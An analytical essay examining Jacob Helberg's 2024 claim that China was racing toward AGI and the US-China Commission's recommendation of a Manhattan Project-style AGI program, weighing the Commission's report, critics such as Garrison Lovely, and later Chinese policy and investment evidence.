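# Jacob Helberg's claim that China is racing toward AGI, and the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

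## The recommendation and Helberg's argument for it

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI ordinarily means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all mental tasks. Jacob Helberg, a member of the Commission, defended the idea to Reuters by saying that China was racing toward AGI. Critics answered that the Commission had offered almost no evidence of such a race. The dispute is about both whether Helberg was right about China and whether the program would be a good idea if he was.

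### The Commission and its 2024 report

Congress created the Commission in October 2000, around the time it granted China permanent normal trade relations, which cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization. Until then, Congress had debated China's trade status every year, and members used the debate to air complaints about human rights, trade and security. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *25 Years of the US-China Commission* (2026), commissioner Randall Schriver described the Commission as a replacement for this yearly chance to air complaints. He also repeated a colleague's line that Congress created it because it distrusted both China and the US administration.

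The Commission has 12 members, none of whom serve in Congress. Each of the four party leaders in the House and Senate picks three, which makes six Republicans and six Democrats. The Commission can only advise. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said on the same podcast that its advice carries some weight because all 12 members have to agree on the annual report, so a senator can cite any idea in it as one that both parties' appointees approved. Kuiken spent two decades as a Senate aide, the last few years as national security adviser to the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, and used to look to the Commission for ideas.

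The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) opens with a letter from chairman Robin Cleveland and vice chair Reva Price describing how the Commission prepared it. The Commission held six public hearings, heard 59 expert witnesses, received classified and unclassified briefings, and set a cutoff of October 11, 2024. All 12 members voted for the report. It contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners marked as the most important. The AGI program is listed first among the ten. The letter does not present their order as a ranking, though Kuiken has since called the program the Commission's "number one recommendation".

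The unanimous vote shows that none of the 12 commissioners objected to anything in the nearly 800-page report strongly enough to block it, but not that they were all keen on each item, let alone that they shared one commissioner's reasons for it. *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024), which presented the report to the public, discusses competition in semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and singles out export controls, import controls and reviews of outbound investment. It does not mention AGI or the Manhattan Project. The omission is weak evidence of anything because Cleveland was leaving security matters to Price, but it is odd to launch a proposal of this size without mentioning it.

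### What the Commission asked Congress to do

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Its scientists at first feared that Germany might build one before them. The US Army ran the project, and companies and universities did much of the work under contract. It produced the first atomic bombs in 1945.

The recommendation, which borrows the Manhattan Project's name, is fewer than 150 words long. It calls for a program dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability, then lists two specific measures.

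First, Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Congress normally appropriates money a year at a time, but a company that must build a power supply and order chips years ahead wants a customer who can commit for as long as the work takes. Multiyear authority would let the government make that commitment.

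Under the second measure, the secretary of defense would give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the highest US defense priority rating, and it obliges suppliers to fill the rated orders before all others. Where chips or electrical transformers are scarce, other buyers would wait longer. The rating gives priority access to resources but no funding, although MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described it as giving AI programs "top funding and resources". The Commission did not define the "ecosystem", so it is unclear whether the rating would cover only chips and servers or also the power equipment behind them.

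The recommendation also names no sum, no deadline and no agency to run the program. When Axios asked in February 2025 what the project would involve, Kuiken answered that it had to be contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". He compared it with the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project, which he described as contracts with industry. The comparison is fair as to how the work was done, but the government owned the bombs at the end, and the Commission's text leaves it unclear who would own the AGI. "Acquiring" a capability suggests that the government would have it. The contracting measure, however, aims at "U.S. AGI leadership", which private American companies could provide without giving the government anything.

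The text also contains no plan for keeping AGI under human control. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control, he said that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" which "we're gonna have to confront". His answer addressed who should hold the technology but not whether anyone could control it.

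### A definition with two finishing lines

The Commission's definition of AGI is less clear than the ordinary one. It covers systems that at least equal human abilities in every kind of thinking, but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". On the day the Commission's report was published, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that these are different thresholds, and that it is unclear what achieving AGI under this definition would mean.

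A system that does every kind of mental work about as well as a competent professional would meet the first threshold, but it would fail the second as long as one leading mathematician or trial lawyer still did better work. Read strictly, the definition requires both, which makes the first redundant, because anything that beats the best human at every task is already as good as humans in every domain. On that reading, the Commission was asking for what many people in the field would call superintelligence. A more charitable reader could take the first half as the definition and the second as a prediction that a machine with human breadth and a computer's speed and memory would soon surpass everybody. The Commission may well have meant this, but that is not what it wrote.

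The difference would matter to anyone drafting the contracts, since they would have to define when the program is finished. It matters as much for the claim about China. Evidence that a Chinese laboratory wants to match human abilities is evidence of racing toward AGI in the first sense, but may not be evidence of racing toward it in the second.

The Washington Times (2024) and MeriTalk both quoted the Commission as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the Commission's current PDFs and Lovely's article have "surpass". The Commission probably corrected an early version, since two newsrooms are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. The difference does not affect the argument.

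### Whose idea it was

Kuiken proposed the program and Helberg helped to develop it, according to Kuiken, who has given the only first-hand account. He told Axios about what he had said to his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, a podcast released in January 2026, he described the AGI project as something "which Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg worked with me on". Sims was another commissioner. Helberg then defended the proposal in public, and his remark to Reuters was so widely repeated that the whole proposal is easily mistaken for his.

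The distinction matters for more than credit, because Kuiken's own argument for moving first does not depend on Helberg's statement about what China was doing.

### What Helberg said, and the argument in it

In November 2024, Helberg defended the recommendation in a few sentences, which Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters on the day of publication in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*. He said history shows that countries "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power. He also said that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was "critical that we take them extremely seriously". He called energy a serious bottleneck for training large AI models and suggested easier permits for data centers, a much smaller measure than a Manhattan Project, as an example of how government and industry could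 work together.

At the time, Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. He was also a venture capital investor and an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, reported that he was a close friend of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which would have been an obvious candidate for the contracts. These ties don't show that he was wrong, but they are a reason to ask for his evidence.

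Put in order, the argument looks like this:

1. China is racing toward AGI.
2. Whoever is first to AGI can shift the global balance of power.
3. The United States must therefore mobilize to be first.

Helberg stated premise 1 outright. Lovely objected at once that the report contained no evidence for it.

Premise 2 is partly Helberg's and partly a reconstruction. He made a hedged generalization about history ("can often"), not a claim about AGI. Premise 2 adds the assumptions that AGI would bring a change of the relevant kind and that the first country to *build* it would also be the first to *exploit* it. The second assumption may not hold, because one country can invent a technology and another can put it to better use. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the technology chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report, makes a bolder claim. It says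 that the country that secures a lead in key technologies, above all those with first-mover advantages, "will tip the balance of power in its favor". A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain that goes to whoever obtains a technology first. But the sentence introduces a chapter that covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries together, and it does not claim that AGI offers a first-mover advantage.

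Statement 3, the conclusion, is reconstructed from the recommendation Helberg was defending. He asked only, in his comments to Reuters, that Americans take China "extremely seriously", which they could do in many ways, including tighter export controls and better intelligence on Chinese laboratories. The call for wartime mobilization comes from the document he voted for.

### The February hearing: "parity means the West is losing"

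Nine months earlier, Helberg had explained more fully why technology matters in the rivalry with China. He did so in his opening statement at a hearing on February 1, 2024, which he chaired with commissioner Michael Wessel and which the Commission later used for its technology chapter. The statement, printed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), is the best guide to the thinking behind premise 2.

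Helberg began by arguing that the United States cannot deter a great power if the world doubts it would win a war, and that it cannot be sure of winning without superior technology. He called AI "a factory for intelligence", a system that can find a flaw in an enemy's software, pick out tanks in a satellite image or anticipate an adversary's next move. He said such a system could solve "any puzzle", which is the closest the statement comes to AGI, but his examples are all particular tasks that a military could assign to separate, specialized programs.

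He then turned to the economy. Nigeria has more than 21 times Israel's population and 37 billion barrels of oil, he said, yet Israel has the larger economy and the stronger army, and "the reason is technology". The comparison illustrates that population does not decide everything, but it is weak evidence that technology does, because it covers only two countries, which also differ in schooling, institutions and capital.

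Helberg's main argument in the statement was based on China's population. A country's GDP is its population multiplied by its output per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if it caught up in technology and its output per person rose to the American level, its GDP would be four times as large. Helberg added that "maybe" its military would be four times as large too. He concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that "technology dominance should be our north star".

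The multiplication is correct, and it implies more than he concluded. If Chinese output per person is some fraction *k* of the American level, China's GDP is 4*k* times America's. The two economies are equal when *k* is one quarter, and China's is twice as large when *k* is one half. So the United States would lose the larger economy long before China matched it in output per person. A narrow lead in technology would not prevent this, because the United States would need to stay more than four times as productive per person for as long as the population gap lasts.

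The assumptions around the multiplication are weaker. Helberg's scenario has China matching the United States in both technology and productivity, but matching its technology would not guarantee matching its productivity, since countries with access to much the same machines can differ widely in how much their workers produce. The military figure assumes that both countries spend the same share of GDP on defense. The four-to-one ratio compares China with the United States alone, but Helberg concludes that "the West" would lose at parity. Adding the roughly 450 million people of the European Union and Japan's 120 million or so to the American side lowers the ratio to about one and a half to one.

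Even if all of this is granted, it follows only that the United States should want to stay well ahead in technology, including AI. The measures he went on to discuss, a forced sale or ban of TikTok and a "comprehensive rethink" of the technology trade with China, fit that aim. He did not mention AGI in the statement. The arithmetic is an equally good argument for leading in robotics, machine tools, or anything else that raises output per person. It supports an AGI program in particular only if AGI would raise productivity so much more than other technologies that having it would by itself determine the value of *k*. Many people in the AI industry believe something like this, and Helberg may have been one of them, but he did not argue for it at the hearing. The arithmetic also doesn't support premise 1, because it is the same whether or not anyone in Beijing is trying to build AGI.

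## Whether the report showed that China was racing

Lovely searched all 793 pages of the report and objected that it held no evidence that China was racing toward AGI. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it, and asked why the Commission had left the evidence out if Helberg had any. He was also bothered that the Reuters story by Martina and Tong carried Helberg's claim unchallenged, since far more people would read a 300-word Reuters story than the Commission's 800-page report. Helberg had not answered Lovely's request for comment when Lovely's article appeared.

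Lovely accepted that the Chinese Communist Party has long wanted to lead the world in AI. But a government can want that without trying to build AGI, since a country might aim to lead in more specific uses of AI, such as factory robots and medical imaging. Lovely also wrote that he was not denying that China was rushing to build AGI. He objected that the Commission's report had not shown it.

The technology chapter supports him. In that chapter, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission mentioned AGI only in the recommendation. It did not mention AGI in the AI section that follows, which runs to about 26 pages, or in the closing discussion of what Chinese technology means for the United States. The Commission therefore gave no argument in the chapter for its first recommendation, or any evidence that China had a similar plan.

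The February 2024 hearing did include a panel on a Chinese race, but its title in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript, "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum", refers to military modernization. One witness on the panel, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warned in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024) that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". On the next panel, Luong (2024) covered investment and the institutions behind China's commercial AI. The Commission used the hearing as a source on research spending, online influence operations and the military balance, but not for any claim about AGI.

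### What the chapter does show

The Commission made a good case that China wants AI leadership. In May 2017, Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player of the board game Go, a defeat that Chinese commentators have called the country's "Sputnik moment". Two months later, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls a "seminal document". The plan set the goal of making China a world leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In 2024, Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to bring digital technology into traditional industries.

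The Commission also cited an estimate that state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, before a further $47.5 billion fund in May 2024. It said a project to build data centers in China's western provinces, where power and land are cheap, had received about $6.2 billion from the government and more than $28.4 billion from other sources.

The best numbers on military AI came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which examined almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and classed 119 as directly related to AI. Of these, 38% were for autonomous vehicles, 17% for intelligence and surveillance, and only 4% for command and control. The Commission cautioned that this was a dated snapshot from before ChatGPT.

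All of this is consistent with China racing toward AGI, but it is equally consistent with China wanting better drones, more productive factories and chips that Washington could not cut off. The Commission itself attributed the chip spending to the last of these motives. The evidence therefore does not show which explanation is right.

Some details in the chapter don't fit well with the claim that China was racing. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, complained that there were "too many" and that they wasted computing power. At least 16 local governments were handing out coupons for subsidized time at state-run data centers. A government racing to build AGI would more likely gather its scarce chips in a few places than give out coupons for them. The chapter also describes a language model that an institute under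 China's internet regulator was building. The model is based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy and takes its answers from a fixed pool of official documents, so it is far from a general intelligence.

The closest thing in the chapter to a Chinese Manhattan Project is Project 596, the program that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. The Chinese state has therefore run a crash program before and could presumably run another, but this doesn't show that one was under way in 2024.

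### Being behind is not the same as not racing

The Commission also reported that China was behind in most of what AI needs. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Industry insiders put Chinese models at least a year behind American ones in February 2024, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said two months later that the gap was at least two years. By June, some analysts thought two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4, which was by then a year old. American companies were buying tens of thousands of advanced chips, which two analysts of Chinese technology considered "largely out of reach" for Chinese companies. Some Chinese firms, however, got around export controls by renting such chips through the cloud.

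Censorship also burdened companies, which had to test a chatbot on 20,000 to 70,000 questions before releasing it and submit a list of 5,000 to 10,000 questions the chatbot would refuse to answer. About half of the questions on that list concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party.

China's weakness is evidence about how soon it could build AGI if it tried. We can infer much less from it about whether China was trying, as Helberg claimed. A country that is behind may hurry to catch up, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union first tested four years after the United States. Or it may decide that it is cheaper to let others go first and copy them.

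### Problems with Lovely's own evidence

Besides pointing to a gap in the report, Lovely offered some evidence that China's plans were ordinary industrial policy, but this part of his article is weaker.

His main evidence was the 2017 plan, which aims for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Lovely converted this to about $190 billion "in today's dollars" and compared it with market forecasts for 2030 of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. He concluded that the Chinese target was only slightly higher than the forecast and would fall short of global dominance.

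Lovely's conversion of 1 trillion yuan to dollars looks too high. At the Commission's exchange rate of 7.25 yuan to the dollar, it is about $138 billion. OpenGov Asia gave $150 billion when the plan was new, and American inflation since then would raise that to roughly $190 billion, which may be how Lovely got his number. If anything, the correction helps his argument, because $138 billion is below the forecast for China, while his number is above it.

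More seriously, Lovely left out the larger target. OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* records that the State Council also wanted related industries worth 10 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $1.4 trillion at the same rate. That figure can't be compared directly with a forecast for the AI market, because it includes industries that AI is only supposed to stimulate. Still, it makes the plan look much more ambitious than he suggested.

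Neither figure shows whether officials wanted AGI, because a target for industrial output only specifies how large they wanted the industry to be. The omission weakens Lovely's claim that the plan was modest, but not his distinction between AI leadership and AGI.

He also cited signs that Chinese leaders worried about AI safety, including Xi Jinping's call for dialogue when he met Joe Biden in Peru that month. Lovely was right to advise skepticism about these signs. The Commission listed similar gestures, such as China's attendance at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, alongside China's refusal to support an American-led declaration on military AI. Worrying about AGI is also compatible with building it, and several American companies do both.

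Lovely's count of 344 endnotes is wrong too. The Commission restarted its note numbering in each chapter, and the technology chapter alone has 626. His mistake made the report look less well sourced than it was. But none of those 626 notes supports a claim about Chinese AGI, and that weakens Helberg's case more than it would if the chapter had few notes.

### The forum exchange

Lovely reposted his article on an online forum, where one reader welcomed the challenge to Helberg but called the article itself "badly flawed". The reader thought that a public document from 2017 was useless for guessing what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. Almost everyone had changed their minds about AI since then, and if China had adopted a secret policy of racing, it had probably done so recently. (The same reader doubted that China was racing yet, but feared that an American program might persuade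 it to start.)

This is a fair criticism of how Lovely used the plan. It applies equally to the Commission, which started its account of Chinese ambitions from the same plan. It does not support Helberg's claim, because the possibility of a recent secret decision is not evidence that anyone made one.

Lovely, who posts on the forum as garrison, conceded that the 2017 plan was not the best guide to China's intentions. He also said that Chinese companies may be closely following American companies that openly want to build AGI, even if China *as a country* is not racing toward it. Helberg needed the claim about the country to be true, because he said that China was racing and used that to defend a government program.

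The two also argued about the report's technical mistakes. Lovely had noticed references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, since ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5. The Commission had also called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company, and had written that AI models "can transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. These are errors, but "ChatGPT-3" appears only once in the chapter's AI section, and a footnote nine pages after the "transmit" sentence gives a sensible definition of generative AI.

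The reader thought that Lovely was nitpicking, because people can get such details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely replied that the mistakes were basic, and that a commission proposing an AI arms race should have had someone who knew the subject read the draft. Both points are reasonable, but neither is evidence about China's intentions, since someone who mistakes OpenAI for a model could still have excellent information about the Chinese government.

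The errors do weaken one of Lovely's own arguments, though. In the same exchange he argued that the Commission's failure to find evidence of a race was "actually pretty convincing evidence in itself" that there was none. But the sloppier the report was, the less we can infer from that failure.

### How much the silence proves

The strength of Lovely's inference depends on how likely the Commission was to publish evidence of a race if China was racing. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

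Suppose that a reader starts out thinking it 50% likely that China is racing. If China is racing, the report will contain evidence of it 60% of the time. If China is not racing, the report will still contain apparent evidence 10% of the time, because the authors might misread a speech or take a company's slogan for state policy. The chance of silence is then 40% if China is racing and 90% if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that China is racing, given that the report is silent, is

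(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

So the silence lowers the probability from 50% to about 31%, which is a substantial change, though nowhere near a refutation.

If the authors barely looked, their chance of finding evidence might be only 15% if China were racing and 5% if it were not. The chances of finding none would then be 85% and 95%, and the same calculation gives about a 47% probability that China was racing, so the lack of evidence barely changes the starting estimate of 50%.

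One point in favor of the first case is that the Commission studied Chinese technology at length and had every reason to use evidence that would have supported its leading recommendation. But the chapter covers chips, computing power, models and data, and not what sort of AI China is trying to build. That question was not obscure, since a House subcommittee had held a hearing in September 2023 partly on "China's progress toward general artificial intelligence (AGI)", where Hannas gave the testimony *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation* (2023). Hannas worked at CSET, whose research on chips and military contracts the Commission used, but the Commission's AI section doesn't discuss his testimony on AGI.

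It seems much more likely that the Commission didn't investigate whether China was racing than that it investigated and found no evidence. If so, Lovely overstated what the report's silence proves. But his original objection doesn't depend on that silence. Helberg made a factual claim to defend a very large program, and he or the Commission should have supported it.

### The classified annex

Another possible reason for the silence is that the evidence was secret. In a second forum thread, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a commenter doubted Helberg's claim unless he and his colleagues had "additional evidence". They could have had some, since the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Congress in the letter accompanying its report that it put key insights from its briefings, some of them classified,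 either in the public report or, "as appropriate", in a classified annex.

The letter gives examples of what the briefings covered, including Taiwan's priorities, business conditions in Hong Kong and China's overhead surveillance. AI is not among them, but this means little because they are only examples. It matters more that Helberg told Reuters China was racing without mentioning secret evidence, since an official who has seen evidence he can't discuss can usually say that he has seen it.

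Kuiken's account also makes it less likely that the commissioners had secret evidence. When he proposed the program to them, he told them not to rely on the intelligence agencies to announce one day that China was further ahead than they had thought. He probably wouldn't have argued this way if the agencies had already told them that.

### Kuiken's argument from surprise

Kuiken's advice not to wait for the agencies is part of a reply to critics like Lovely. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he recalled telling his colleagues to expect to be surprised, at any time, by how advanced China was and how quickly it was moving. He argued that the United States should therefore act with "some level of decisiveness" before it had proof. On this view, the lack of evidence doesn't weaken the case for acting, because by the time the evidence arrives it may be too late to use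 it.

This argument has some merit. The Soviet Union had already tested an atomic bomb in 1949 when American intelligence analysts estimated that it would most likely have one by the middle of 1953. Kuiken's prediction also came true quickly. According to the Commission's information, which ran to October 2024, Chinese models were one to two years behind American ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, which surprised many people in Washington. Commissioner Randall Schriver, interviewed with Kuiken, called the timing "really quite helpful", but he meant for tightening export controls, which does not require an AGI program.

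In May 2025 Kuiken went further. According to The Washington Times (2025), he told an audience at CNAS that the Chinese were doing better than Americans thought. He said, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", and added, "We should assume that at all times."

The problem with the assumption is that it applies "at all times." If a Chinese laboratory releases a mediocre model, it must be hiding a better one. If it releases an excellent model, China is doing better than Americans thought and is presumably still hiding its best. If the intelligence agencies report that they can find no secret program, Kuiken has already advised against relying on them. No observation could count against the assumption, so none can support it. Someone who held it in 2005, or held it about fusion power, could defend it in the same way.

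Kuiken could fairly reply that he was recommending a policy, not describing a fact. People insure their houses without believing that they are on fire. His argument is respectable as a case for insurance, but it then has to be judged by comparing the size of the risk with the cost of the program. At the same event, he estimated that the program would need $10 billion to $30 billion over a number of years. His argument also doesn't support Helberg's claim that China was racing toward AGI.

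Kuiken was also talking about how advanced China is, which is a somewhat different question from whether it is racing toward AGI. A country can have better models than anyone expected and still intend to use them for industry and drones. It can also badly want AGI and be nowhere near building it. DeepSeek's release showed that Americans had underestimated a Chinese company's abilities, not that the Chinese government had decided to race.

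The assumption could be tested by looking for what a hidden project would need. A serious attempt at AGI would require very many advanced chips, which the Commission thought Chinese firms struggled to get. It would also require buildings to house the chips and enough electricity to run them, both of which are hard to hide from satellites. Finally, it would need many of China's best researchers, who might suddenly stop publishing. This sign gave away the original Manhattan Project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn that they were probably building a bomb.

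## What racing toward AGI means, and whether China is doing it

"China is racing towards AGI" combines several claims, and different evidence bears on each of them. A company can want AGI while its government wants better factories, and a government can list AGI among its aims without paying for it. Split up, Helberg's sentence says that:

1. Chinese companies say they aim at AGI.
2. The Chinese state has made AGI a goal.
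3. China is committing resources to AGI on the scale it needs.
4. China's leaders act as if being first to AGI were urgent and decisive.

Helberg's claim is true only if all four conditions hold, because ambitious founders and a research program don't amount to a national race unless the country is also funding the effort and trying to win. Evidence that wasn't available by November 2024 can help show whether Helberg was right, but not whether he was justified in making the claim then.

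Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, told a U.S. House committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two races with China. One was for commercial dominance, by which he meant an economic, military and geopolitical edge. The other was toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". Beall gave no evidence that China was trying to build superintelligence, but his worry didn't depend on that, because he thought any nation's success could bring an existential crisis. If he is right that there are two races, the plentiful evidence about the commercial one can't simply be counted as evidence about the other.

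### What the companies say

Several leading Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", collects their statements. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie of Zhipu spoke of planning for AGI with the aim of leading the world. High Capacity, a newsletter by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, dates Liang's statement to a 2024 interview. The interview came out that July, so Helberg could have cited it.

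Alibaba's clearest statements about AGI came after Helberg's claim. In early 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "ultimate goal" and said AGI would be able to do more than 80% of what humans can. That September he called AGI a certainty and named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal instead.

Founders have reasons to talk this way whether or not they mean it, since a grand aim attracts researchers and investors. This explains Liang's statement less well than most. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for all of its work, and Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. One prominent investor, Allen Zhu, had dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional". (After DeepSeek's success, Zhu said the company was "almost making me believe in AGI".)

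Other companies were less keen on AGI. Baidu's Robin Li said nobody yet knew how to reach it. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had backed away from building foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. Selina Xu, a technology analyst, said on a Center for Humane Technology podcast in 2025 that most Chinese companies outside a few leading laboratories were thinking about applications and AI-enabled hardware.

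### A Chinese term with two meanings

Official documents are harder to interpret because the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general or general-purpose, so the phrase can mean a machine that matches humans at everything or merely a model that does many jobs, as ChatGPT already did in 2023. Fynn Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English translations, which translators choose among according to context.

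State media don't make clear whether the term means AGI. *Economic Daily*, a government newspaper, defined it as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which sounds much like AGI. An article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, contrasted the term only with specialized AI.

Company statements can be clearer. When Wu spoke in September 2025, he used the English letters "AGI" in a Chinese sentence and went on to discuss superintelligence, so there is little doubt which meaning he intended.

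### What the state had said by November 2024

The best evidence Helberg could have cited was one sentence from an April 2023 meeting on the economy held by the Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), the meeting concluded that "importance must be attached to the development of artificial general intelligence", while staying "on high alert against risks". Xinhua is China's state news agency, so its choice of "artificial general intelligence" slightly favors the stronger translation. The sentence follows one about charging stations for electric cars, and the rest of the long summary covers housing, local debt, jobs and the grain harvest. But no earlier Politburo summary had promoted general AI, and the Commission's technology chapter did not mention this one.

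The city of Beijing acted on it within weeks by announcing measures to promote general AI. These included a "data partnership" with nine initial members and subsidized computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a state supercomputing center. Heide reported that the city called the need for computing power "urgent". Chan is less impressed by such plans. He found that the measures used "AGI" and "AI" almost interchangeably and promised the same support for data, models and applications as ordinary AI policy.

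The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is better evidence because its purpose is clearer. The city and two national ministries backed its creation in 2020. Its task was to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is a fair description of AGI.

Researchers at Georgetown's CSET had also been warning about Chinese AGI research for some time. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* refers to "China's push toward AGI" and argues that the United States and its allies lacked the means to follow it in enough detail. Because it studies scientific work, it is good evidence that Chinese scientists were pursuing AGI, but weaker evidence of how much the leadership cared. Helberg could still have cited it in support of his claim.

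### What the state has said since

In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* made the strongest public case that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. It argues that Beijing wants both breakthroughs in general models and the use of AI throughout the economy, and that these aims support each other. Useful products bring in money and political support for the research. If this is right, China's many policies on using AI in factories and hospitals are not evidence that it isn't also pursuing AGI.

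This is a good objection to a careless version of the skeptical view, but the evidence that China is racing toward AGI in particular is weak. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should "win superiority in the field of AI", which the Jamestown Foundation took as a tacit endorsement of AGI. But Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) does not mention AGI, and its headline includes an instruction to officials to "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications".

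Something similar happened with the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), China's August plan for spreading "AI+" through industry, science and government. The Jamestown Foundation said the plan set "AGI-linked targets", but the phrases it quoted were about AI agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy". Xu said the plan didn't mention AGI at all. If every policy on large models counts as a policy on AGI, then China is certainly pursuing AGI, but so is any other country that subsidizes chatbots.

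The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, is better evidence because it does use the term. It calls for China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in an online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Despite its title, the post says that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published by AI Safety in China, calls the wording "deliberately cautious", because "exploring pathways" implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one method. The writer Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), noticed that the government's 2026 work report left AGI out. She concluded that AGI was important enough for the five-year plan but not pressing enough for the one-year plan.

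A month later, Kyle Chan (2026) told the House select committee on China that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. This goes slightly too far, because a government that tells its researchers to explore paths to general AI has some interest in achieving it, even on the weaker translation.

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes takes a position between Chan's and the Jamestown Foundation's. Stokes, who had testified at Helberg's hearing in 2024, considered four interpretations of China's pursuit of AGI and concluded that the truth was probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it was not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it was in Silicon Valley, and might never be. His view fits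 the documents better than either of the simpler ones. Since AGI was still rising as a priority in 2026, it must have been a lower one when Helberg spoke.

### Money and chips

Nobody knows what AGI would cost, so the natural comparison is with what American companies are spending in the hope of building it. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent more than $200 billion on capital investment. Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI, according to ChinaTalk, while Moonshot had received $1 billion from Alibaba. China's industry ministry included general AI in a funding round after the Politburo's 2023 statement, but the projects aimed for data centers with 1,024 advanced chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

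The difference had grown by 2026. Chan testified that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of about $163 billion each, or nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. The comparison leaves out other Chinese companies, which also spend heavily, and much of the American money pays for ordinary cloud computing. But Alibaba is one of China's largest AI investors, and the others seem unlikely to make up the difference.

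In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, about $28 billion a year. The support was to cover AI models and computing centers, as well as robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and the like).

China spends less partly because it can't buy the chips, so its total spending is a poor guide to its intent. How it divides the chips it has is a better guide. ChinaTalk cited an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several very large clusters, but they were spread among many small data centers that were often partly idle. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking on the podcast with Xu, said that a government gathering chips for a Manhattan Project would probably not tell officials all over the country to use AI in health care and manufacturing.

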